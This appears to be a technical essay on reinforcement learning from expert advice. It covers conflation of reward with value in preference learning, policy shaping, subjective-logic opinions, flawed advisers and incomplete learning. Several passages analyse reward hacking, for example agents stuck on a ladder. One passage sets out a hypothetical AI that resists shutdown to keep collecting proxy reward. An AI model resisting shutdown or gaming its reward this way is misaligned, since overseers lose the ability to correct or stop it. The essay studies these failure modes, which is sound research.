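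Theorem 2 follows from this. If the expert compares enough single steps to link every state to every other, directly or through a chain of comparisons, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. The conflation is then complete, with β = 1. More data would not correct it, because the theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons.

In the three-state example, if we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.63 and the terminal goal 19.81. Going on to the terminal goal is better than staying at the instrumental goal by about 1.19, so 77% of the time the expert recommends going on. The expert also prefers leaving the common state to staying there. Both recommendations are correct. But an agent that receives these values as rewards earns 18.63 per step by staying at the instrumental goal and only 0.38 by always moving, so it stays at the instrumental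 goal.

Theorem 3 shows that this failure occurs for every ε between 0 and 1 if M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε = 1/100, this threshold is about 1.01. The terminal goal is worth pursuing only if M is greater than 1, so at this ε the failure covers nearly every case in which the agent should pursue it.

Comparisons of single steps are an extreme case. Longer clips contain more of the rewards the agent actually received, and Marklund and colleagues expect the learned reward to become a mixture of reward and value. They do not calculate β for this case, so it is unclear how long the clips must be to reduce β to a harmless level.

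### Why differences of value are harmless

Adding value as a reward does harm because the agent collects it again at every step it spends in a valuable state. Designers could instead keep the true reward and add only the change in value, V*(s′) − V*(s), for each step from state s to state s′. The agent would then gain 18.63 on entering the instrumental goal and 1.19 on entering the terminal goal, and lose 19.81 on returning to the common state. These amounts cancel, apart from rounding. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets no bonus and still loses 1 per step, so always moving remains the best policy. These changes in value are potential-based bonuses with V* as the potential, so even an expert's mistaken estimates of value would leave the best policy unchanged if added this way.

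According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), a learned reward can also take a safe form. If experts judge each action by how much worse it is than the best one available, the network learns the *optimal advantage*, the value of an action minus the value of the state where the agent takes it. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. At the instrumental goal, the advantage of moving is 0 and that of staying is −1.19. An agent with these rewards can never earn more than zero, so it gains nothing by staying, and its best policy is the same as under the true reward.

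When two clips start in the same state and chance plays no part, the starting value cancels, so an expert of this kind prefers the same clip as one who judges clips by their final state. The outcome then depends on whether the designers define the learned reward for each state or for each action in each state. Marklund and colleagues analyse a reward for each state, so the network can reward an action only by raising the reward of the state it leads to. With a reward for each action in each state, the network can reward the action directly.

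This safety depends on accurate estimates. In a task without discounting, a small error can give a loop a positive total reward, and the agent then does best by repeating it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent has an incentive to end the run, even in a task where it should keep going. The 2023 study tested this with simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds, comparing agents that treated the learned advantage as a reward with agents that chose the action with the highest estimated advantage. Their performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, the total reward of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better.

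### Evidence from Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. The agents learned from demonstrations and from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program chose the clip with more points, but in some runs the researchers hired people to choose.

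Ibarz and colleagues told the people judging the clips to consider only the outcome visible in each one, yet these people still rewarded the means. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In games that require a lot of exploration, they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. These preferences created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

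People's comparisons produced clearly worse results than the program's in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and better results only in *Beamrider*. Some of the damage came from mistaken labels rather than from rewarding the means. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong, and *Montezuma's Revenge* is very sensitive to such mistakes.

Marklund and colleagues rely on a different experiment from the same study, in which Ibarz and colleagues froze finished reward functions and trained new agents on them. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the agents' learned reward went up while their scores collapsed. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stopped at the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch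 him.

The ladder looks very much like the instrumental goal in the three-state example, but it is weak evidence about expert advice. The frozen reward functions appear to come from runs in which the program made the comparisons, and the program counted only the points within each clip. It could not have preferred the ladder for what lay beyond it. (Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, attributes the episode to human choices in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, but *Montezuma's Revenge* was not one of their seven Atari games.)

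The learning method itself may have moved the reward to the ladder. Ibarz and colleagues found that their learned rewards were less accurate over short intervals, and that agents could exploit this imprecise timing. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the method gives positive rewards to any behaviour that is usually followed by high rewards. If so, a learned reward can reflect value as well as reward, even when the person or program making the comparisons keeps the two separate.

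Lasting exploitation occurred only with the frozen rewards. When people or the program kept making comparisons during training, they could mark down the new behaviour as soon as it became common. This is consistent with Theorem 2, in which unlimited comparisons do not help, because the theorem assumes that the expert's values never change. A person who has watched an agent stand on a ladder for an hour would probably stop preferring clips of it there.

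Rewarding the means can also help. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent that explores at random seldom passes another car. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent they taught did better than one trained with a similar algorithm on the game's own reward. Points in *Enduro* arrive continuously as the car drives, so pursuing the means does not stop the agent from scoring.

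### Which environments are sensitive

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that together make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them often.

When rewards are sparse, reaching the goal nearly always ends the episode, as winning does in NetHack. Whether the agent can keep collecting the expert's reward without pursuing the goal depends on the environment. In NetHack, a healthy, well-equipped hero on an early level has better prospects than a weak one, so an expert might reasonably reward the agent for keeping its hero in that condition. But if the hero can stay on that level safely for a long time, the agent may earn more from the expert's reward by never making the dangerous descent.

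One of the paper's two hypothetical examples outside games is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute or so at first, then for longer and longer periods. If the AI learns its reward from comparisons of professional transcripts, it may treat a short abstention as an end in itself. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the AI would earn the most by asking for short abstentions indefinitely.

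The other example is an AI system that people want to shut down. Researchers have long worried that a system might resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goals once it is off. In this example, shutdown is the terminal goal, and the system receives a proxy reward for each step towards it. The system can then earn more reward by staying on and repeating those steps than by shutting down.

In both cases, the developers could notice the behaviour and correct the reward. Marklund and colleagues accept this in the therapist example but point out that the system might then pursue another instrumental goal that needs its own correction. They would prefer a general solution.

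Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and the authors leave a general theorem and experiments in realistic environments to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real systems, where the learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Van Roy's notes from December 2025 rely on the same small example and the same ladder. The Atari experiments predate the theory by years and were not designed to measure conflation or to vary the two properties. A more direct test would keep the expert's comparisons the same, make the terminal goal gradually harder to revisit, and see when the agent stops pursuing it.

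### Learning reward and value separately

As a remedy, Marklund and Van Roy propose estimating two functions from the same comparisons, one for reward and one for value. The program predicts people's choices from the rewards inside each clip plus the value of the clip's final state, but the agent trains only on the reward function. If people judge clips only by the rewards inside them, the program can still fit their choices by setting all the values to zero.

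This method can also separate what experts want from what they wrongly believe. In one example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure as quickly as possible. Someone who mistakenly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right may prefer a clip of it heading left. A program that assumes the person knows the layout would infer a large reward at the left edge. A program that estimates reward and value separately can infer that the person places a high value on the left edge, and leave the treasure as the only reward.

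The researchers tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed it could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The program recovered the same reward from either person's choices. However, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than twice the 6,800 that Ibarz and colleagues used for an Atari game. The researchers had made the task harder by leaving out pairs of clips that ended in the same square. The program learned faster from such pairs, in which the final values cancel.

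The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, so the experiment can't show how well the method would work with real experts. Marklund and colleagues also doubt that any method will separate reward from value perfectly. In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a remaining β of 0.05 would do no harm, but 0.07 would keep the agent at the instrumental goal.

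## Expert advice about which actions to take

Experts can also tell the agent directly what to do. Such *action advice* changes which actions the agent tries, and therefore which outcomes it can learn from, but it need not add a bonus to the objective reward. In small test environments, action advice has often sped up learning greatly, but in most of these tests the advice was correct.

### Overriding, reweighting and demonstrating

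The simplest approach is to override the agent's choice whenever the expert has a recommendation. Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Actor-Advisor* with a simulated robot that had to find a charging station without falling off a table. A backup rule forced the robot to turn whenever it came too close to an edge. The robot's own policy does not change in such a state, because the rule allows only one action, whatever the policy prefers. This hardly matters at the edge of a table, where the engineers know the rule is right, but when the advice is subjective, the agent cannot learn whether another action would have been better.

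*Policy shaping* is a gentler method that adjusts the agent's probability of taking each action instead of choosing for the agent. Plisnier and colleagues multiply the agent's probability for each action by the adviser's, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent gives left 0.9 and right 0.1, while the adviser gives left 0.2 and right 0.8. The products are 0.18 and 0.08, which become 0.69 and 0.31. If experience later raises the agent's own probability for left to 0.99, the combined probability rises to 0.96, even though the adviser still recommends right. However, if the adviser gives an action a probability of zero, the combined probability stays at zero regardless of what the agent learns.

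In one experiment, the researchers used an adviser that was partly wrong. They trained an agent to cross a grid of five rooms, then moved two of the doors and used the trained agent to advise a new one. The adviser was nearly certain of every action, including those that now led into a wall. The researchers therefore added 1 to each of its probabilities before multiplying, so that a recommended action counted at most twice as much as any other. The new agent learned much faster than one without advice. An agent that started from the old policy and kept training had great difficulty adjusting to the moved doors.

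Experts can also provide *demonstrations*, which are recordings of someone or something doing the task. The agent trains on these before it starts to practise, which gives it a first guess that its own experience can gradually replace. The potentials that Wiewiora showed to be equivalent to initial value estimates also provide such a first guess.

### Expressing an opinion in numbers

An expert's recommendation should presumably count for less when the expert is unsure. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) develop a form of policy shaping based on this idea and demonstrate it on Frozen Lake, a grid that the agent has to cross from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, including falling into a hole, which ends the run.

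Before training, the expert rates some of the cells from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good). The software then has to convert each rating into a change in the agent's policy. Dagenais and David argue that an ordinary probability is not enough for this, because an expert who gives a statement a probability of 0.5 might have evenly balanced evidence or no evidence at all. They use *subjective logic*, a system described in a 2016 book by Jøsang, in which an opinion about a statement has four parts:

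- The *belief* b is the weight in favour of the statement.
- The *disbelief* d is the weight against it.
- The *uncertainty* u is the weight that the expert leaves uncommitted.
- The *base rate* a is the probability that the statement would have without any evidence.

The first three always add up to 1. To turn an opinion into a single probability, the base rate decides how much of the uncommitted weight counts in favour:

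P = b + a·u

Suppose an expert's opinion on the statement "stepping right is a good move" is b = 0.6, d = 0.1 and u = 0.3. With four possible moves, the base rate is 1/4, so P = 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675. An expert who knows nothing has u = 1, which gives P = 0.25, the probability of picking that move at random.

Once the software has a value for u, it calculates b and d by dividing the remaining weight according to the rating, so the expert never has to supply them. A rating of +2 puts all of the remaining weight into belief, −2 puts it all into disbelief, and 0 splits it evenly. A rating of +1 puts three quarters into belief, so at u = 0.2 it gives b = 0.6 and d = 0.2.

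### Combining the opinion with the policy

An untrained agent gives each of the four moves a probability of 0.25. The software treats a probability p as an opinion with no uncertainty, where the belief is p and the disbelief is 1 − p. For every move that leads into a rated cell, it then fuses this opinion with the expert's. Dagenais and David chose a method called *belief constraint fusion*, which suits parties who have made up their minds and will not compromise. The fused belief is

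harmony / (1 − conflict)

where harmony is p(b + u), the weight on which the two opinions are compatible in favour of the move, and conflict is b(1 − p) + dp, the weight on which they contradict each other. In the example, harmony is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and conflict is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.475. The new probability is 0.225 / 0.525, or about 0.43. The other three moves are still at 0.25, so the software rescales all four to add up to 1. Stepping right ends up at 0.36 and each of the others at 0.21.

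The agent therefore never uses the 0.675. Because its own opinion has no uncertainty, the base rate drops out of the calculation, and the formula simplifies to a rule about the odds of the move, p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × (b + u) / (d + u)

The strongest negative rating, −2, multiplies the odds by u, and the strongest positive rating, +2, divides them by u. At u = 0.5, a warning about a hole lowers the final probability of stepping into it from 0.25 to 0.16, and praise for the goal raises the probability of stepping there to 0.35. At u = 0.8, the same ratings have less effect, giving probabilities of 0.22 and 0.28. At u = 0, a warning reduces the probability of stepping into the hole to zero.

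The software makes these changes once, before training, and the agent then learns from the objective reward as usual.

### Estimating uncertainty from distance

People find it hard to put a number on their own uncertainty, so Dagenais and David recommend calculating it. Their simplest formula assumes that experts know most about what is close to them:

u = distance to the rated cell / greatest possible distance

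On a 4 × 4 grid with the expert in the bottom left corner, the furthest cell is six steps away. A rating for a hole three steps away has u = 0.5, and a rating for one five steps away has u = 0.83. A rating for the cell in the opposite corner has u = 1, so it has no effect. If an expert only knows about closer cells, the designers can make u reach its maximum at a shorter distance.

For engineering problems, Dagenais and David suggest measuring distance by how far apart two designs are, or by how much a person knows about the subject. They have only tested physical distance on a grid, though.

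### Results with accurate advisers

The main experiments used a 12 × 12 lake with 27 holes. Each agent had 10,000 attempts, and the researchers averaged its total successes over 30 repetitions. An agent moving at random succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts. An agent that learned without advice averaged 607 successes in its 10,000 attempts.

The researchers compared two kinds of adviser. One was an "oracle", a program that had access to the map and rated either every cell or only the holes and the goal. The other was a person who also knew the map but could rate only 10% or 5% of the cells. In these tests, the researchers set u themselves and used the same value for every rating. The table gives the average number of successes.

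| Uncertainty u | Oracle, all cells | Oracle, holes and goal | Person, 10% of cells | Person, 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,386 | 9,444 | 8,908 | 7,576 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 7,835 | 8,608 | 4,657 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,218 | 4,727 | 1,718 |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,089 | 2,738 | 1,360 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 878 | 1,908 | 629 |

By rating about seven cells accurately, a person who was certain increased the number of successes more than twelvefold. Dagenais and David conclude that even uncertain opinions improve performance, and every average in the table is above 607, although 629 is practically the same.

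However, only the weight that the software gives the ratings changes from row to row, not their quality. The table therefore measures how much doubting good advice hurts the agent's performance. None of the experiments included bad advice, so they can't show whether a high u would protect the agent from it.

In a separate test, two people advised the agent from different corners of the lake. Each rated 10% of the cells, and the software calculated u from distance. The agent averaged 7,552 successes when one person was at the start and the other at the goal, and 4,925 when they were in the other two corners. The researchers attribute the difference to advice having more influence near the start, near the goal and along the path between them. These advisers had only partial knowledge, but they also rated holes and goals correctly.

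A follow-up, *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), applies the method to software engineering. Engineers often describe a system in a formal model and change it with rules called *model transformations*. A task such as repairing a faulty model can take a long sequence of these rules, and the agent learns which rule to apply next. The experiments again used a 12 × 12 Frozen Lake, with the four moves written as transformations, so they do not yet show whether the method works on real engineering problems.

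The follow-up draws more cautious conclusions about uncertain advice. Every kind of advice clearly helped up to u = 0.4. At u = 0.6 and above, Dagenais and David report no statistically significant difference from an agent without advice, which averaged 698 successes. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 5,094 they report at u = 0.6 for the agent whose oracle rated every cell, since 30 repetitions should be enough to distinguish that from 698. At u = 0.8, the agent whose oracle rated only the holes and the goal did slightly worse than the one without advice, with 524 successes. One of the two researchers acted as the human adviser and knew the whole map, so the favourable results are a poor guide to how an outside expert would do.

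### A sensible rule that did harm

Even correct advice can damage learning if the agent receives it in the wrong way. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) used a simplified version of the Atari game *Kangaroo*, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her child. With no enemies in the game, the agent learned a nearly optimal policy by itself. The researchers then added the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", which they expected to speed up learning. Instead, the agent got stuck in a loop of climbing down ladders in order to climb them again.

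The rule was reasonable, and the agent received no extra reward for following it. But the researchers had built it in by raising the agent's estimated value for going up, and an agent uses the estimated values in one state to work out the values of actions that lead to that state.

A small calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the software always keeps the value of going up at least 0.1 above that of every other action on the ladder. Doing nothing leaves the kangaroo in the same place, so with a discount factor of 0.99, its value is 0.99 times the value of being there. The software then sets the value of going up to 0.1 more than that. This makes being on the ladder more valuable, which raises the value of doing nothing, which pushes up the value of going up once more. The process levels off only at

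0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

even if no reward ever arrives. Once the kangaroo has left the ladder at the top, the rule no longer applies, and climbing back down leads to a state that seems to be worth 10.

If the software had only made the agent more likely to choose "up", the value estimates would still have come from the game's rewards alone. Policy invariant explicit shaping, a method from Behboudian and colleagues, keeps advice in a separate estimate so that it doesn't alter the values learned from reward.

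The ladder result is anecdotal, because Golivand and colleagues describe it in a paragraph without reporting how the agent's score changed. They do report how many of the three rules on a reference list each trained agent followed. The agent with the ladder rule followed all three, as did the agent without advice. The number dropped to two only when they combined the ladder rule with reward shaping.

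Their own proposal lets the agent ask for advice where it needs it. After each round of training, the software finds the state in which the agent's action probabilities are most evenly spread and asks the expert what to do there. The expert can also say which facts the advice depends on. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, for example, the expert recommends moving up because oxygen is low, and the agent then applies this advice whenever oxygen is low, whatever else is on the screen. With only five questions, agents that received reasons as well as actions scored 110 after 300,000 steps, compared with 40 for agents that received only actions.

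The first group also followed 75% of the reference rules, compared with 44% for the other group and 21% for agents without any advice. These percentages are less informative than the scores because the language model GPT-5 wrote the reference rules, so the percentages measure how closely a policy agrees with another adviser's opinion of good play. Agents that ask for advice can also miss their own mistakes, because an agent has no reason to ask about a choice it is confident in.

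### Imperfect demonstrations from a language model

Language models can now produce demonstrations at very little cost. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote advisers as short programs of if-then rules. Some advisers walked in circles or repeated the same few actions. The researchers tested them on MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which the agent receives a reward only when it completes the task.

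In the first method, the adviser attempts the task many times, and the agent trains on the attempts that succeeded. When the agent then starts to practise, it follows the adviser a quarter of the time, acts at random another quarter, and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. The shares of advised and random actions each fall to 2.5% during the first fifth of training. On three tasks with keys, doors and boxes, these agents learned much sooner than agents without help, which received almost no reward for most of training.

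To test how much the quality of advice matters, Kadkol and Wong wrote a bad, a good and a very good adviser by hand, imitating the range they had seen from the language model. On two simple tasks, reaching a goal square and unlocking a door, the quality of advice mattered mainly early in training. Within a million steps, agents earned similar returns whichever adviser they had.

In a harder task, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. The bad adviser reacted only to the square ahead and might try the door before getting the key. With this adviser, the agent earned almost nothing for the first 500,000 steps and then levelled off at a return of about 0.1. Agents with the two better advisers started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving throughout training. This is probably because discarding failed attempts only helps if the adviser succeeds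 reasonably often. An adviser that seldom gets the steps in the right order provides few good examples, and practising with it produces few more.

An agent trained on an adviser's actions tends to copy the adviser's mistakes. To avoid this, Kadkol and Wong's second method gives the agent initial estimates of how much reward follows from each situation, instead of training it on the adviser's actions. They obtain these estimates by training a separate network to imitate the adviser, letting it play, and recording the rewards. The agent starts with no preference among the actions available in a situation, so it does not begin by repeating the adviser's mistakes. During practice, it still follows the adviser some of the time, as in the first method.

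Both methods were tested on the box task with an adviser that could do it perfectly until one or two of its eight skills were replaced with random actions. An agent without help earned almost nothing throughout. Agents that had copied the damaged adviser's actions began well, but their returns then collapsed to nearly zero. When the adviser had one damaged skill, their returns had recovered to only about 0.4 to 0.7 after two million steps. Returns did not collapse with the second method, and most agents whose adviser had one damaged skill reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. The main exception was the agent whose adviser wandered at random instead of walking to the box. That adviser's own return was only about 0.2, and the agent caught up with the others only near the end of training. The worst pair of damaged skills, walking to the door and walking to the box, limited the agent's return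 to about 0.6.

This is the best evidence here that agents can overcome faulty advice, but the faults were random. An adviser that wanders at random will sometimes find the box, and the agent can then learn that being near the box is promising. The agent could not learn this from an adviser that systematically went to the wrong corner.

### Experts who are confident and wrong

Dagenais and David's method depends entirely on u to limit the damage from bad advice. If experts know they might be wrong, u is high and their mistakes have little effect. But experts will report a low u if they are wrong without realising it, or if they know the facts but have different aims. For example, the NetHack player who avoids armour by choice can be completely certain about leaving it on the floor.

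Suppose the only route to the goal passes through three cells in a row that an expert has wrongly rated −2. Without advice, an untrained agent takes the three correct steps about once in 64 tries. If the expert reports u = 0.5, the probability of each correct step falls to 0.16, and the agent gets through about once in 244 tries. At u = 0.05, the probability is about 0.021, and the agent succeeds about once in 100,000 tries. An agent with 10,000 attempts would probably never reach the goal, and with a sparse reward, its failures would do little to correct the ratings.

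Calculating u from distance avoids asking experts how sure they are. This is an advantage because Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. But the method assumes people are right about what is close to them. An experienced NetHack player is as close to the game's long-term strategy as anyone can be, but may still have had little clear feedback on it.

Designers can also limit an expert's influence however confident the expert is, as Plisnier and colleagues did by adding 1 to every probability. Designers using Dagenais and David's method could set a minimum for u. But such a limit weakens good advice as well as bad. In the Frozen Lake experiments, raising u from 0 to 0.6 reduced the successes of an agent with a well-informed human adviser from 8,908 to 2,738. To discount only the bad advice, designers need other evidence about which experts to trust, such as the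 results of following each expert's advice.

### From grid worlds to open-ended environments

The 12 × 12 Frozen Lake has 144 cells and four moves, so the policy consists of 576 probabilities. Because the map is the same in every attempt, a correct rating stays correct. NetHack's levels change with every game, so advice about a particular square is useless in the next game. Experts therefore have to give rules for kinds of situations, such as moving up when oxygen is low. A rule covers far more situations than a rating, including some the expert never thought of.

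The method would also need to change, because an agent for a game like NetHack usually stores its policy in a neural network, which has no separate, adjustable number for each action in each state. Dagenais and David say that combining opinions with such networks is a harder problem, and they leave it to future work.

The box task is closer to an open-ended environment in some ways. The agent sees only part of its surroundings, has to do several things in the right order, and makes no progress without help. Even so, a complete solution fits into eight if-then rules. Kadkol and Wong had a perfect adviser that they could damage one skill at a time, and Dagenais and David had a map that let them program an oracle. Nobody can write an oracle for an open-ended environment. The reweighting formula would work the same way there, and an overconfident expert could still suppress a good action, but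 the designers would have no map to check the advice against.

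## Why sparse rewards are slow to correct wrong advice

Advice reaches an agent before it has results of its own, so one can treat the advice as a *prior*, meaning the belief someone holds before seeing the evidence. *Bayes' rule* then states how far new evidence should move that belief:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

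The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes how a decision-maker can use the same rule to take in an expert's opinion. The decision-maker treats the opinion as data and weights it by a subjective judgement of the expert's competence. Once the designers have made that judgement, correcting a wrong opinion depends on how much evidence the agent needs and whether it ever collects that much.

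### How much evidence a sparse reward provides

Suppose an agent can follow plan A, which succeeds in 2% of episodes, or plan B, which succeeds in 4%. An episode is one complete attempt at the task. To tell the plans apart reliably, the agent needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

episodes of each. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the plans are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the real difference.

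Over those 2,280 episodes, the agent sees about 23 successes with plan A and 46 with plan B, and nearly all its information comes from these successes. If the success rates were 20% and 40%, the agent would need about 80 episodes of each plan. At 0.02% and 0.04%, it would need about 118,000 of each.

Now suppose an expert is 99% sure that plan B succeeds only 1% of the time, and gives the remaining 1% to the true figure of 4%. Each success with plan B multiplies the odds in favour of 4% by four, while each failure multiplies them by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97. Plan B becomes the better choice once the agent gives the 4% figure a probability above one third. On average, this takes roughly 150 episodes of plan B. (The number is much lower than 1,140 because 1% and 4% are further apart, and because the agent switches as soon as plan B looks slightly better.)

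If the expert were 99.9999% sure, correcting the advice would take roughly 510 episodes. Reducing the expert's stated chance of being wrong by a factor of ten thousand therefore only about triples the number of tests. Even a strong prior adds little delay as long as the agent keeps testing plan B.

### Agents that never collect the evidence

An agent that always takes the option it thinks best is called *greedy*. Suppose it knows from long experience that plan A succeeds 2% of the time, and accepts the expert's opinion that plan B succeeds about 1% of the time. It will choose plan A in every episode, and because plan A's results contain no information about plan B, it will never revise its opinion of plan B. If plan B actually succeeds 4% of the time, the agent will miss about 20,000 successes over a million episodes.

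A losing streak can lead a greedy agent to test the expert's advice, but this is much less likely when the agent has more experience. If its estimate for plan A rests on 2 successes in 100 episodes, there is about a one-in-five chance that a losing streak will at some point lower that estimate to the expert's figure for plan B, and the agent will then try plan B. If the estimate rests on 20 successes in 1,000 episodes, the chance is less than one in a million.

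Unjustified praise does much less harm than an unjustified warning, because a greedy agent tests plans the expert overrates but never tests those the expert has talked it out of. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that a third plan succeeds 4% of the time, when it really succeeds 1% of the time. The agent follows the advice, sees few successes, and returns to plan A after roughly 320 episodes, missing about three successes as a result.

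Greedy agents also get stuck without any advice. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) analyses an agent that tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest success rate so far. If every option has failed, it chooses at random until one succeeds, and after that it never picks an option with a success rate of zero. With plans A and B, the first success comes from plan A about a third of the time, and the agent then stays with plan A forever. The expert's warning makes this outcome almost certain.

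More complex agents can have this problem too. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), earlier work proved that similar failures remain likely when a greedy agent starts with many samples of each option, and that they also affect agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The best-known exceptions are problems in which the agent sees new circumstances before each choice and the reward depends linearly on them. The changing circumstances presumably lead the agent to vary its choices without deliberate exploration.

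### Incomplete learning

A more sophisticated agent would consider that trying plan B now might bring better results later. Economists have studied this problem since *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applied it to a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. According to the summary of Rothschild's result in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the truth. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) attributes this *incomplete learning* to the opportunity cost of experiments, since a seller who tests one price gives up the expected profit from another.

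Suppose the expert's 1% estimate for plan B is an average, with a three-in-four chance that plan B never succeeds and a one-in-four chance that it succeeds 4% of the time. The agent knows that plan A succeeds 2% of the time, and it discounts each episode's reward by a factor γ relative to the one before. A single success would prove that plan B is better, so the optimal policy is to try plan B until it succeeds or has failed so many times that further tests are no longer worthwhile. The table shows that number of failures and the chance that the agent gives up on plan B when it actually succeeds 4% of the time.

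| Discount factor γ | Failures before giving up | Chance of missing the better plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 (never tries) | 100% |
| 0.99 | 13 | 59% |
| 0.999 | 65 | 7% |
| 0.9999 | 120 | 0.7% |

Giving up is the right decision for each of these agents, given what the expert told it and how much it discounts future rewards. Agents that discount less collect more evidence, and Harrison and colleagues note that discounting is crucial to this type of result. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that learning is complete when there is no discounting. But designers who train an agent for a fixed number of episodes can't wait indefinitely for it to learn, and a sparse reward uses up those episodes quickly.

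An agent can even stop learning while it keeps receiving feedback. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller knows that one of two demand models is true. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first model and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is about 0.78 under the first model and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, both models predict a sale half the time, so the seller cannot learn from a sale or a refusal which one is true.

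A greedy seller who gives the second model a probability of two thirds will charge exactly 1, because that price maximises expected revenue given that belief. If the probability came from an adviser, the seller would keep it forever and lose 6% or 8% of the best possible revenue, depending on which model is true. Harrison and colleagues show that a greedy seller who starts with other beliefs can also drift to this price and stay there.

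These agents consider the truth possible, but an expert might rule it out, for instance by insisting that plan B succeeds either 0.5% or 1% of the time. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) studies agents whose prior is wrong in this way and whose actions determine what data they see. It finds that if such an agent settles on a behaviour, that behaviour is consistent with its beliefs, and those beliefs fit the resulting data as well as the prior allows. There may be several such outcomes, and the initial beliefs can make one of them almost certain.

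### Penalties for departing from an expert's policy

Designers can also build the prior into the agent's objective. They give the agent an expert's policy, π_expert, and subtract a penalty for departing from it. For a single decision, the agent then maximises

Σ π(a)R(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_expert(a))

where R(a) is the expected reward of action a, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ. Developers of language models often use this penalty in fine-tuning, with the model's original behaviour in the role of the expert.

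The best policy has an exact formula:

π(a) = π_expert(a) × exp(R(a)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof, which rewrites the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the agent's policy and this one. The first term doesn't depend on the agent's policy, and the KL divergence is smallest when the two policies are the same. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(R(a)/β) as the evidence.

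If every reward is zero, the evidence is the same for every action, so the best policy copies the expert exactly. Now suppose only one action has a reward, and the expert gives it a probability of one in a million. For the agent to take that action half of the time, exp(R/β) must be about a million, so R/β is about 13.8. With a reward of 1, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises how often the agent takes the action from 2% to 99.8% of the time.

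The formula gives the best policy when the rewards are already known. An agent that starts as a copy of the expert has to discover them, and it will try this action about once in a million decisions. If the action is rewarded only 4% of the time, the agent makes an average of 25 million decisions before it sees the first reward. The action's expected reward also falls from 1 to 0.04, so the evidence for it carries less weight against the expert's advice. Against an alternative with an expected reward of 0.02, the action reaches even odds only when β is below about 0.0014, which is a very weak penalty.

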